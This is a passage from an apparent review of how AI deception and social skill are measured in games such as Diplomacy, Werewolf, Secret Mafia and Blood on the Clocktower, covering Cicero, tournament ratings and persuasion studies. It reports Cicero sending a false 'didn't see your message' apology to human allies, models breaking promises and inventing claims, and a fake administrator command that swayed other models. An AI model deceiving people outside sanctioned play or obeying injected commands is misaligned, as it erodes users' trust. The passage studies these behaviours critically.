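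Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did as each of the seven powers, from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy. But people in these games faced three to five copies of Cicero, which may have predicted one another more easily than the humans could predict them. The league games had one Cicero among six people, so they avoid this problem and are better evidence of its strength.

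The persuasion gap is unlikely to be pure chance either. People and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, which implies roughly 180 attempts between people and 560 by Cicero on people. A ten-point gap is about three standard errors if the attempts are independent, though they aren't quite, since many come from the same games. But skill may not explain the whole gap. Players' guesses about who was a program improved steadily, reaching an F-score of 0.81 by the end, on a scale where 1 means no mistakes. Some people may have ignored Cicero's advice because it came from a program or from the player who was winning.

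The measure of persuasion counts a recipient's change of mind as persuasion even when something other than the sender's message caused it. It also misses persuasion about alliances, because it covers only specific moves. When the researchers checked its output, 81% of the cases it detected were correct, and it had detected 72% of the real cases.

The measure of broken commitments is much less reliable. In a check of 4,792 messages, it found 20 real broken commitments, missed 8 and raised 19 false alarms, a precision of 0.51. It wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the messages that broke no commitment, more than half of Cicero's total rate of 0.76% with people. If false alarms were equally common for everyone, correcting for them would make Cicero look even more reliable, with a rate of around 0.5% against 1.6% between people. But the parser sometimes wrongly infers moves from short replies such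 as "Sure". If people wrote more of these replies than Cicero did, their measured rate is inflated and the real gap is smaller.

Cicero had a low rate of broken promises, but it could also be dishonest without breaking one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero. According to Zijlstra, once Cicero had decided to do something an ally would dislike, the filters tended to reject every honest message about it, and Cicero went silent. On the next turn it would often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Players frequently accepted this and kept working with it, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them repeatedly.

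The apology was false, but it broke no commitment about a move, so Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector would have missed it. It also shows that Cicero's messages could influence people in ways that a count of adopted suggestions leaves out. Zijlstra thinks Cicero probably picked up the line from human games, where players often say it after a silence. The line can help an alliance even if Cicero has no idea how the ally feels.

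The format may have either hurt or helped Cicero. Each game stopped after 14 movement turns, with ten minutes for each negotiation. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that longer turns might improve communication. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure in the league helped hide Cicero's mistakes. If so, longer games would be harder for it.

So the study gives good reason not to infer persuasive skill from Cicero's wins, but it doesn't show how many of those games Cicero would have won without talking. The obvious experiment is to restrict its messages in games with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed five to ten games in which Cicero could send only information about moves, but a sample that small could detect only a very large effect.

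### Language models at the board

Since 2025, researchers have also been testing general-purpose models at Diplomacy, mostly against other programs. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text and lets any language model play the full game. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a much smaller model. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with Kimi-K2 close behind. The best models scored well even though 6–14% of models' orders were invalid.

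When Duffy and colleagues then had o3 and Kimi-K2 play without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points when they could talk (p = 0.79). The researchers guess that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. If they are right, better diplomacy can lower a model's score, but they did not test whether the difference between the two margins was statistically significant.

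An even simpler change had a large effect. The models tended to leave their units where they were, so the researchers rewrote the instructions, telling them to attack and warning that holding still never wins. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10. A reader who saw only the two win rates might think they came from different models, and that the second was a far better negotiator.

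The same study also tested persuasion directly. A model played Turkey, which every other power regarded as an enemy, and had one round of messages to change their minds. Mistral-Small, another small model, played all the other powers. Lying succeeded 11% of the time, while a fake command from an administrator, telling the recipient to obey, succeeded 31% of the time. A simple count of successes would include the fake command because it changed the other players' attitudes, but it exploits how language models treat instructions and would probably only puzzle a person.

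The models also broke many of their promises, from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. These figures are shares of promises, so they aren't comparable with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages. Another language model judged what counted as a promise and whether the player kept it, and repeated judgements agreed only moderately.

Other recent work uses Diplomacy in narrower ways. *DipLLM* (2025) compares a language model trained for the game with Cicero, but only in games without messages, so it doesn't test the negotiation that people found unconvincing in Cicero. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) runs each arrangement of players with and without negotiation, a comparison every such benchmark needs. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's value model to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive, so calculation can help even with spotting a trap, which seems like a social task.

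By 2026 the players were much stronger models. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a related conquest game with private negotiations. In one match, a player pretends to forgive an ally's betrayal, rebuilds the alliance, and then betrays the ally to win. This looks like skilled deception, but we can't tell from one match how often it works or whether it would work on people.

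### Persuasion since Cicero

Cicero used a 2.7-billion-parameter language model from 2022, so its poor record at persuading people is weak evidence about current systems, which have since beaten expert human persuaders outside games. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

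The advantage extended to donations in another experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

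Most of the advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems supplied. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human speed and length, it matched debaters who had since had extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). That is still an elite performance, and far better than Cicero's. But across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than false ones. A persuader can therefore succeed by making many claims, without reading the listener particularly closely.

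Diplomacy requires a different kind of persuasion. The people in these experiments had no reason to think their partner would gain at their expense, and they didn't have to rely on its promises. Diplomacy players have to consider both risks. Cicero sent far more messages than the people it played but convinced them less often. A current model would very likely argue better than Cicero did, but only games with people can measure whether its rivals would trust it enough to move their armies.

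## Tournaments between language models in games of deception

In games of deception, language models mostly play against one another, and the organisers rank them by the results. The usual game is Werewolf, also known as Mafia, which is the best-known hidden-role game.

### Six players, two liars

A version called Secret Mafia has six players: a doctor, a detective, two ordinary villagers and two Mafia, who know each other. Each night the Mafia secretly choose somebody to kill, the doctor chooses somebody to protect, and the detective investigates one player. Each day the survivors talk in public and vote to eliminate a suspect. The village wins by eliminating both Mafia, and the Mafia win once they at least equal the other survivors in number.

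These rules favour the Mafia heavily. Suppose that the doctor and the detective achieve nothing and that each vote eliminates a random survivor. The first night leaves two Mafia and three others. The first vote eliminates an innocent player with probability 3/5, which leaves two against two, and the Mafia win. If it eliminates a Mafia member instead, another night leaves one Mafia and two others, and the next vote eliminates the last Mafia member with probability 1/3. The village therefore wins 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15 of such games, or about 13%, and the Mafia win the other 87% without any successful deception.

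### What a rating predicts

Tournaments usually report Elo ratings, numbers fitted to wins and losses that predict who will beat whom within one pool of players. If A and B have ratings *R*A and *R*B, the predicted probability that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

When A is 430 points ahead, the exponent is −430/400 = −1.075. Ten to that power is 0.084, so P is 1/1.084, or about 92%. After each game, a simple system adds *K* × (result − P) to A's rating and subtracts the same amount from B's. The result is 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses, and *K* sets how fast ratings change. With *K* at 20, A gains 1.6 points for a win and loses 18.4 for a loss.

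The rating formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would change no prediction. A model could therefore lead the ranking, perhaps by a wide margin, even if every model in the pool were bad at deception. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, a Werewolf ranking led by GPT-5, warns that the model in last place isn't necessarily bad, because the organisers had picked models that already played reasonably well. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that ratings from another such tournament can't be compared with human ability, since that would require human players in the pool.

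### The MindGames audit

The organisers and participants of MindGames, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, checked what its leaderboards had measured (*MINDGAMES*, 2026). In the competition, 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games: Colonel Blotto, Secret Mafia, a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players chat and then each decide whether to cooperate with or betray each of the others, over several rounds. In Codenames, one partner gives a one-word clue to several words on a board, and the other guesses which words it refers to.

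An agent makes an error when it attempts something the rules don't allow or writes a move that the software can't read. Errors were common in the final stage:

| Game | Players | Final-stage games | Games with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | 1,491 | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1,012 | 0% |
| Codenames | 4 | 879 | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | 882 | 50.3% |

The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma is partly an artefact of the software, which replaced every invalid move with "cooperate". In Secret Mafia, the software silently corrected a doctor's attempt to protect a dead player, but it removed anyone who cast two invalid votes in a row.

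Errors were far more frequent in the division for small models (under 9 billion parameters). The top-ranked agent, from the team RLGaming, erred in 4 of its 130 games, while other players, including those on its own side, erred in 129. In 61 of the games, another player's error counted as a forfeit. Secret Mafia games that ended early because of errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve, which left little time for deception.

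A player's rating can rise because of other players' errors, even though those errors also hurt teammates. When roles are dealt at random, a careless player is on the opposite side from any particular careful player in 8 games out of 15. The careless player's blunders therefore help the careful player slightly more often than they hurt, and they always hurt the careless player's own side. The competition used TrueSkill, a rating system that also tracks the uncertainty of each estimate, but it too credits a win regardless of its cause.

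A single bad agent can affect almost every game in a small pool. Seven small agents qualified for the final ranking and each game seats six, so nobody sat out often. These were the top five:

| Team | Games | Games in which its agent erred | Games in which another player erred | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 129 | 73.1% |
| Tungsten | 132 | 10 | 131 | 64.4% |
| Odyssean | 106 | 0 | 105 | 46.2% |
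| Phoebus | 122 | 11 | 121 | 48.4% |
| Order of the Phoenix | 132 | 111 | 92 | 13.6% |

*MINDGAMES* concludes that error survival dominated the Secret Mafia rankings. That conclusion fits the bottom of this table better than the top. Odyssean's agent made no errors and still won less than half its games, so RLGaming's agent must have done something else better. It may have been better at lying or at spotting liars, but the ranking isn't enough to tell, because only one of its 130 games was free of errors.

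The organisers propose that if more than about 30% of games in any live tournament contain an error, and unfinished games typically stop before half their expected length, readers should take a high rank as a sign of robustness to other players' failures, not of strategic skill. Secret Mafia crossed both thresholds. Codenames crossed only the first, and the organisers treat its ranking as a mixture of skill and error avoidance.

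Their other remedy is a set of frozen opponents. A new agent plays 198 games, 96 of them Secret Mafia, against top small agents from the 2025 final that made few fatal errors. The schedule balances seats and roles. Only the new agent's rating changes, so scores from different years are comparable. Using fixed opponents also stops teams from raising their ratings by repeatedly beating weak agents that the organisers kept online, as some did in the competition's first stage.

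The frozen set has limits, some of which its makers point out. It contains only four Secret Mafia agents, while they think a stable ranking needs more than 15, and the score from 96 games has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Developers can also train against a fixed opponent. Attackers beat the Go program KataGo by practising against a frozen copy of it, and a developer could beat the frozen set the same way with an agent that can't cope with other opponents.

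### Small systems trained for the test

Narrow training helped a small model outscore a GPT-5 agent in the MindGames competition. The team In2AI used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the competition's games. Its practice opponents included GPT-5. In the division open to models of any size, it came first across the three games other than Secret Mafia, with a rating of 38.0. A GPT-5 agent that relied on prompts written for each game came second with 37.1.

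The overall rating is the average over the three games, and the small model beat GPT-5 overall because of its lead in the Prisoner's Dilemma (39.5 to 34.9). It was slightly behind in Colonel Blotto (44.5 to 46.0) and Codenames (29.9 to 30.4). Matching GPT-5 is still remarkable for a model of that size, though it would probably not keep up outside the games it had practised. Other trained entries were visibly narrow. RLGaming's entry learned to counter particular Blotto allocations and tended to betray everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, likewise found that training raised a small model's win rate by 48 points in three practised games but by only 15 in three others.

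The second entry, from Team GB, didn't use a language model to choose its moves. The team trained a network of 6.8 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of In2AI's model, using language models only as teachers. It won 78.4% of 1,000 Colonel Blotto games in the team's own tests, but 55.6% in a separate test against language-model opponents. The network adjusts to an opponent's recent moves, which is one thing socially competent people do, but it does so with troop numbers, in a game where the players never speak. If a network like this can win at Blotto, a language model's Blotto rating is weak evidence that it understands people.

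### Werewolf and poker in the Game Arena

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the Werewolf leaderboard of Google DeepMind's Game Arena. Kelly credits them with noticing when a player's votes contradicted that player's public claims and using this to persuade teammates, which is part of playing Werewolf well. But the same two models also led the chess leaderboard, and chess involves no teammates or talk. Perhaps they were simply the strongest reasoners among the models in each game.

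Kelly also announced a poker tournament for early February, in which eight models would play two-player no-limit hold'em, the game that Libratus won by calculation. Even a decisive win would only have shown that the winner was better than seven other models. It could have won by reading its opponents, by playing sound general poker or by being the only one that didn't waste its chips. To tell these explanations apart, an organiser could seat each model against opponents with known bad habits and see whether its play changes.

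### Conspiracies in Blood on the Clocktower

The best evidence of skilled deception comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who spent about $20,000 having models play Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) explains the rules. Every player has a role with a special power. The evil players know one another, and one of them is the Demon, who kills somebody each night. The good players try to execute the Demon in a daily vote before it kills them all. Their information may be false, because evil players lie and some of the game's mechanisms mislead them.

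Patel ran 386 games, each between a good team of copies of one model and an evil team of copies of another. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. As calculated above, that gap predicts a 92% win rate.

In one game, Astra played the evil side against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power would keep working after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The teammate wrote that it was "expendable," especially if the good side had an Undertaker, a player who learns the role of anyone executed. The Demon did so, the good team executed the teammate, and a real Undertaker confirmed that the teammate was evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and evil won.

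In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. One of the good players was the Saint, whose execution makes the good side lose at once. The town had correctly identified the Demon, but an evil player knew that she would inherit the Demon's role if it died. She therefore joined the call to execute the Demon and proposed that the town execute the Saint next if the game continued, because a continuing game would suggest that the accused had been innocent and the Saint had lied. The Saint, sure of being proved right, called this a fair deal.

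Both plans require theory of mind, or something that serves the same purpose in this game. The sacrificed teammate had to foresee what a stranger would discover and what everyone else would conclude from it. Both evil players also wrote down their reasons in private beforehand, so Patel isn't mistaking a lucky accident for a scheme. A player has to recognise when betraying a teammate will win trust, even if it is a stock tactic that any model will have learned from strategy guides. Here the plan fitted the powers in play and the evidence the town was about to receive.

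The examples don't show how often the models deceive this well. Patel chose them because they were striking, and a model that manages a brilliant deception once in fifty games could supply several. The rating doesn't show this either, because it combines skill at lying with skill at catching liars. Blanco (2026) reports in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a summary of Patel's results, that the OpenAI models' advantage came from playing on the good side, where they were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were almost equally good at lying, so the leader owed its lead mostly to being hard to fool.

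### Copies as teammates

Each of Patel's teams consisted of copies of one model, which coordinate easily because they share the same habits. When the doomed player suggested its own execution, the Demon understood why at once, whereas a different model or a person might have hesitated or missed the point. Copies on the good side may also help one another, but they may all fall for the same trick.

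Experiments with mixed teams suggest that an agent's results depend on its teammates. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, built an agent called GRAIL for the good side in Avalon and had it play with weaker teammates against two evil players run by OpenAI's o4-mini. The four-player good side won 25% of its games with either no GRAIL agent or one, 65% with two, and 90% with three or four. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but anyone who saw only the full team's 90% would badly overestimate how much one GRAIL agent helps a team of other agents.

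In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), a Werewolf agent won more often than humans did in the same seat when the other six players were copies of the agent. When the other six were human, the agent did only about as well as a human in that seat.

A designer can avoid the problem by changing one player at a time. The post *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* describes a table of GPT-5-mini players with known win rates, where the tester replaces individual players with the model under test. All the players use pseudonyms, so nobody can tell which model is which. The result then reflects how one model plays among players it can't identify, although those players are all GPT-5-mini.

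### Sides and scaffolding

Role imbalance can distort a ranking if some models are on the stronger side more often. MindGames agents won more often as Mafia than in any other role, as would be expected if votes were random. RLGaming tested several versions of an agent built on one of OpenAI's small models. Improvements to the agent raised its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, but every version won 88–96% of its games as Mafia. Several teams also reported that their models tended to avoid telling outright lies as Mafia. Models can evidently win often as Mafia without being good liars, because the villagers are so bad at identifying them.

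Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes a Blood on the Clocktower tournament in which two models play every match twice, with the same roles but swapped sides. The leaderboard lists each model's win rates as good and as evil separately, next to a rating with a margin of error. The separate win rates are useful because swapping sides makes the comparison between two models fair but doesn't make the game a better test of lying.

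The software around a model, known as scaffolding, can make more difference than the choice of model. The MindGames team Phoebus tested GPT-5-mini in Secret Mafia with three set-ups. It won 15% of its games with minimal instructions, 31.6% with hand-written strategy advice, and 70% when one copy assessed the situation and another chose what to do. But more scaffolding doesn't always help. When the team RLGaming gave its small agent a memory and a list of suspicions to maintain, the agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%, and rose to 45% only after the team had trained it to use them.

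Clocktower Radio requires every model to consider several possible explanations of what has happened before it acts. The organisers report that this significantly improved play for all models, even those that already reason before answering. They also make the models compress their memories of the game, because the game's designers balanced it for people who forget things.

None of this is cheating, and if every model gets the same scaffolding, the ranking still compares the models. But the organisers have supplied part of the reasoning that the game was meant to test. A socially competent person doesn't usually need a reminder that the accused might be telling the truth. The simplest safeguard is to publish results with and without the scaffolding.

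### When people play

*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the most demanding recent study with human players, used a purpose-built system. The team had 17 experienced Werewolf players annotate 331 games with their reasons for each decision. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on these records, then improved it through games with a varied pool of other models. The nine-player games had three werewolves and six villagers, some with special roles.

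The model then faced 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. In 20 games, it controlled one whole side and people played the other. It won 12, seven of ten as the werewolves and five of ten as the villagers. If the sides were equally good, the model would do at least this well about one time in four, so the result is evidence that it could compete with experts, but not that it was better. Its teammates in these games were also copies of itself. In 30 further games that mixed people and models on the same side, its win rate was 61.8%, with a margin of 8.3 points. The people averaged 54%, though three players did better than the model.

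The human players also had to judge whether each of the other players was human. They were right about this model 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4o. Blending in is useful in Werewolf, but a model trained on the speeches of expert players may blend in by copying how they speak.

GRAIL, the Avalon agent, beat people more clearly, though these players were novices. According to Rahimirad and colleagues, it won 10 of 15 games (67%), while an agent based on a reasoning model won 4 of another 15 (27%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. People also rated GRAIL's contributions above the other agent's and in many cases above those of human players.

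Yet GRAIL combines its language model with a separate program that calculates how likely each player is to be evil, using patterns from more than 100,000 recorded games without their chat. The language model reads the chat, judges whether the conversation should raise or lower suspicion of a player, and writes GRAIL's messages. Under a fixed rule, GRAIL then approves a team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil. Rahimirad and colleagues removed Merlin and the other special roles, and GRAIL never plays the evil side, so its wins show skill at detecting deception but not at producing it.

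How well a model deceives other models is a poor guide to how well it deceives people. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024), 13 people took turns playing with eight AI players. The people had no significant advantage in wins, but AI werewolves won somewhat less often than in games without people, and the people often suspected them when other AI players did not. A later agent did better with human players. In *MultiMind* (2025), eight volunteers each played ten short games of Werewolf with four AI players drawn from five types. The type called MultiMind, which had a component trained on human play, won most often of the five and attracted the fewest human votes. This result shows that it outperformed the other agents, but not how it compares with a human liar.

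The turn-based format may have helped the language models in some of these games. *Hidden in Plain Text* argues that speaking in turns is unlike ordinary conversation and may suit language models, since nobody can interrupt them or demand an immediate answer. *Time to Talk* (2025) describes 21 Mafia games without fixed turns, in which 64 people played knowing that one player in each game was a language model. The model sent 8% of the messages, less than an equal share in games that averaged about eight players.

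Most of these studies are older than every model in Patel's comparison of Opus 4.6 with Astra. Even *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (August 2026), in which one person plays with language models, uses GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 in its sample games. Current models would probably deceive human players better than these did, given how well they persuade people outside games. But we can't tell how much better from Patel's ratings, because no humans played in Patel's games.

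## Whether scores in social games agree with other tests and carry over to new games

Researchers can check a game rating by comparing it with other measurements, as Cronbach and Meehl proposed for an anxiety questionnaire. A rating that reflects social competence should agree closely with tests of theory of mind and less closely with tests of factual knowledge. Psychologists call these two properties convergent and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both terms to language models and argues that tests with both properties would let us predict whether a model can do new, related tasks. Researchers can also train a model on some social games and check whether it improves at others, as it should if the training made it more socially competent.

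Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) uses social intelligence as its example of an ability that should not correlate with reasoning scores at all. That seems too strict, because working out what somebody believes takes reasoning. A fairer requirement is that game ratings correlate noticeably more with social tests than with general ones.

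### Ten models and 22 games

He, Zhou and Sap (2026) made this comparison in *SOCIALGYM* for ten language models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, to GPT-5-mini. All ten were therefore well behind the best models of late 2026. The ten models played 4,588 matches of 22 games, including six hidden-role games, four bluffing games, and economic games such as bargaining. In team games, one model played every position on one team and a different model played every position on the other.

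Ratings in the hidden-role games had a correlation of 0.90 with ToMBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about what characters in stories know and believe. They had a correlation of 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. That is the order one would hope for, but ten models are very few. To get a rough 95% interval, convert the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

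which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models, or 0.38 for ten. A correlation of 0.90 gives a *z* of 1.47 and an interval from 0.73 to 2.21, which converts back to correlations of 0.62 and 0.98. Here are the same calculations for several of the study's results (the true intervals are probably a little wider, because these are correlations between rankings):

| Measures compared | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
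|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role rating and theory of mind (ToMBench) | 0.90 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| Hidden-role rating and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.81 | 0.37 to 0.95 |
| Hidden-role rating and privacy (PrivacyLens) | 0.32 | −0.39 to 0.79 |
| Economic rating and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | −0.05 | −0.66 to 0.60 |
| Secret-keeping in Spyfall and theory of mind (FANToM) | 0.91 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| Secret-keeping and general tests (highest of four results) | 0.51 | −0.18 to 0.86 |

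The first two intervals overlap almost completely, but that alone doesn't settle whether the correlations differ, because the same ten models took both tests and their scores on the two tests have a correlation of about 0.83. Even when the calculation allows for this, a gap as large as the one between 0.90 and 0.81 would arise by chance about one time in three. The hidden-role ratings may well track theory of mind better than they track general knowledge, but this study can't show it. Its models also differ enormously in size, so almost any test on which larger models do better would correlate with the ratings. Ten models of similar general ability would be a more informative sample.

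Ratings in the economic games barely correlated with either general knowledge or ToMBench, so the weak correlation with general knowledge is not good evidence of discriminant validity. The ratings come from only two games, and nine of the ten models finished within 64 Elo points of one another, so these games mostly failed to distinguish the models.

He, Zhou and Sap also had another language model read every match and grade the players' social behaviour. Its average grades ranked the models almost exactly as the Elo ratings did, with a correlation of 0.98. But the judge could see who won, so this agreement is not strong independent support for the ratings.

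### How the weakest model came first

Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games. It did well in Sheriff of Nottingham by searching nearly everyone, which takes no insight into who is lying. In this game, merchants carry goods past a sheriff, who can inspect their bags. Merchants may smuggle and offer bribes, and the richest player wins. As sheriff, Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of bags that came with a bribe and 79% of the others. GPT-5-mini usually took the bribe and inspected only 20% of the bags that came with one. A paid bribe earned a sheriff slightly more gold than an inspection did, 3.96 against 3.16 on average, but it also let a smuggler get about 5 gold further ahead.

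In Insider, a group asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one member, the Insider, already knows, and then has to identify the Insider. Qwen3-1.7B's questions were so poor that only 16% of them got a "yes", so the Insider usually had to name the word alone and became the obvious suspect. When one player made an accusation, the others copied it word for word. Qwen3-1.7B's players caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which the group found the word. GPT-5-mini's players asked better questions and found the word together, so a correct guess didn't reveal the Insider, and they caught the Insider only 26% of the time.

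The third game was the Minority Game, in which players try to choose the less popular of two actions. Choosing at random is an equilibrium strategy in this game, so no strategy can beat random choice by much. Each model played only 54 matches of each game, and the models' ranking may be due to luck.

The programs in earlier cases won through calculation or private codes. Qwen3-1.7B won Insider partly because it was bad at asking questions, so its score was misleading in a stranger way.

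### Keeping a secret and winning

A designer can also score what players do during a game, regardless of who wins. In Chameleon, four Citizens know a secret word and each give a clue to it, while a fifth player, the Chameleon, tries to pass as one of them. A Chameleon who is caught can still guess the word. In Spyfall, everyone except the Spy knows a location. He, Zhou and Sap counted how often Citizens kept the word out of their clues and how often the players who knew the location kept it out of public discussion.

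Secret-keeping followed a different pattern from winning. In the two games, it correlated at 0.76 and 0.65 with PrivacyLens, which tests whether a model recognises when sharing private information would be inappropriate. The hidden-role ratings correlated with PrivacyLens at only 0.32. Secret-keeping also correlated more strongly with FANToM, a second theory-of-mind test, than with tests of general knowledge. A valid measure of discretion should show this pattern, although the intervals are again wide. Correlations with another privacy test, ConfAIde, didn't fit this pattern (−0.32 and 0.09) until the researchers rescored it to count only the reply that a model wrote for its character, which raised them to 0.37 and 0.73.

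The Chameleon measure also depends on which part of the game it covers. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue, but in the discussion that followed, GPT-5-mini's Citizens named it in 70% of games and GPT-4o's in 96%. In one game, Citizens gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained that all four pointed to rugby. After such a leak, a caught Chameleon guessed the word 63% of the time, compared with 15% when nobody had named it. The leaks may be partly due to the instructions, which didn't tell Citizens that the Chameleon could read their messages, though most people would work that out.

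Newer models show a similar gap between winning and conduct. *QUACK* (2026) tests models in a hidden-role game in which Geese try to identify the Ducks among them. GPT-5.5 won 81.1% of its games as a Goose, the best result in the study. Yet 16.4% of its claims about locations were made up, and 12.1% of its accusations were unsupported by anything it had seen or heard.

### One rating for five games

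Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, define social intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives in settings that mix cooperation and competition, with varying numbers of participants who communicate over time. They therefore don't treat winning as a sign of some other capacity. Their definition draws on the "reward is enough" hypothesis that pursuing reward is enough to produce all the abilities we call intelligence, including social ones.

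Eight models, from Mistral Small to GPT-5, played 928 matches of five games. In one, players form a coalition and agree how to divide the proceeds. In another, they fish from a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. The other three involve scheduling, alliances and betrayal, and choosing the highest number that nobody else picks. In each round, the players exchange messages in pairs, privately predict one another's actions, then all act at the same time.

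Shoresh and colleagues fitted one Elo rating per model across all five games and measured how well it predicted which of two players would score higher. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The single rating reached 0.67. Allowing each model a separate adjustment for each game raised this only to 0.69, and giving models up to seven separate skills didn't help much either. A single rating therefore has some predictive value across these games, but not a great deal, and the lowest-rated model still beat the highest-rated about a quarter of the time.

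The researchers then measured how players behaved in each match. They computed some measures directly, such as how accurately a player predicted the others and how accurately the others predicted that player (which they call the player's transparency). A language model judged the rest, including how far a player's messages influenced other players' decisions. These measures predicted results better than the ratings did, with an AUC of 0.75, or 0.82 when each measure's importance could vary between games. Influence and transparency were the most useful, followed by learning from earlier rounds. Accuracy in predicting others and depth of planning were the least useful.

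Theory of mind may still matter a good deal, because influencing somebody may require a good idea of what they want, and the measure of accuracy covers only their next action. The behaviour and the result also come from the same match, so some of the agreement between them is almost guaranteed. For example, a player who gets others to accept a proposed split has both influenced them and won a good share. The judgements are fairly noisy too. A second judge model gave the same score 54% of the time and came within one point 81% of the time, but on a scale of 0 to 3, two judges picking scores at random would come within one point 62.5% of the time.

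### Whether winning is social intelligence

If social intelligence is the ability to succeed in varied social games, it makes no sense to ask whether success in them reflects social intelligence. One reason to favor this definition is that we judge people's social skills largely by results, such as whether they make allies and settle disputes, and seldom ask how their brains produce those results. Another is that the usual alternative is to list component skills, and such lists lack a unifying principle, as Shoresh and colleagues point out. Because the definition requires success in varied games, it also avoids counting Libratus and HatBot as socially intelligent, since each plays only one.

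The view defines a single ability, though, only if roughly the same players succeed across different games. Shoresh and colleagues' results give moderate evidence that they do. The models' ranking in a typical game resembled their overall ranking, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.68.

SocialGym's results are less favourable. Its ranking for bluffing games correlated at only 0.47 with its overall ranking, and its ranking for economic games at only 0.04. Chance doesn't explain the low correlation for bluffing games, because random halves of the matches produced similar rankings (a reliability of 0.90). Gemma3-4B came third at bluffing, while Gemma3-27B, a much larger model from the same series, came last. But averaging the five game families with equal weight produced a ranking that correlated at 0.96 with the overall one, so an average over many games is fairly stable even though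 single families disagree.

The validity of the test depends on which games we include and how much each one counts, and winning can't settle those choices. A defender of the view can say that the games must be varied so that flukes like Qwen3-1.7B's wins average out, but somebody still has to choose them. If we dropped the Minority Game because guessing does well in it, we would be relying on some idea of social competence that is independent of winning.

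Averaging also leaves in place any advantage that helps in every game, such as general reasoning. Both teams tested for this by taking away the players' messages. Shoresh and colleagues report that the differences between models shrank considerably, and conclude that their games test more than analytic skill. He, Zhou and Sap went further and replayed the same deals of Werewolf in three ways:

| What villagers could do before voting | Werewolves' win rate, all models | GPT-5-mini's win rate as the village |
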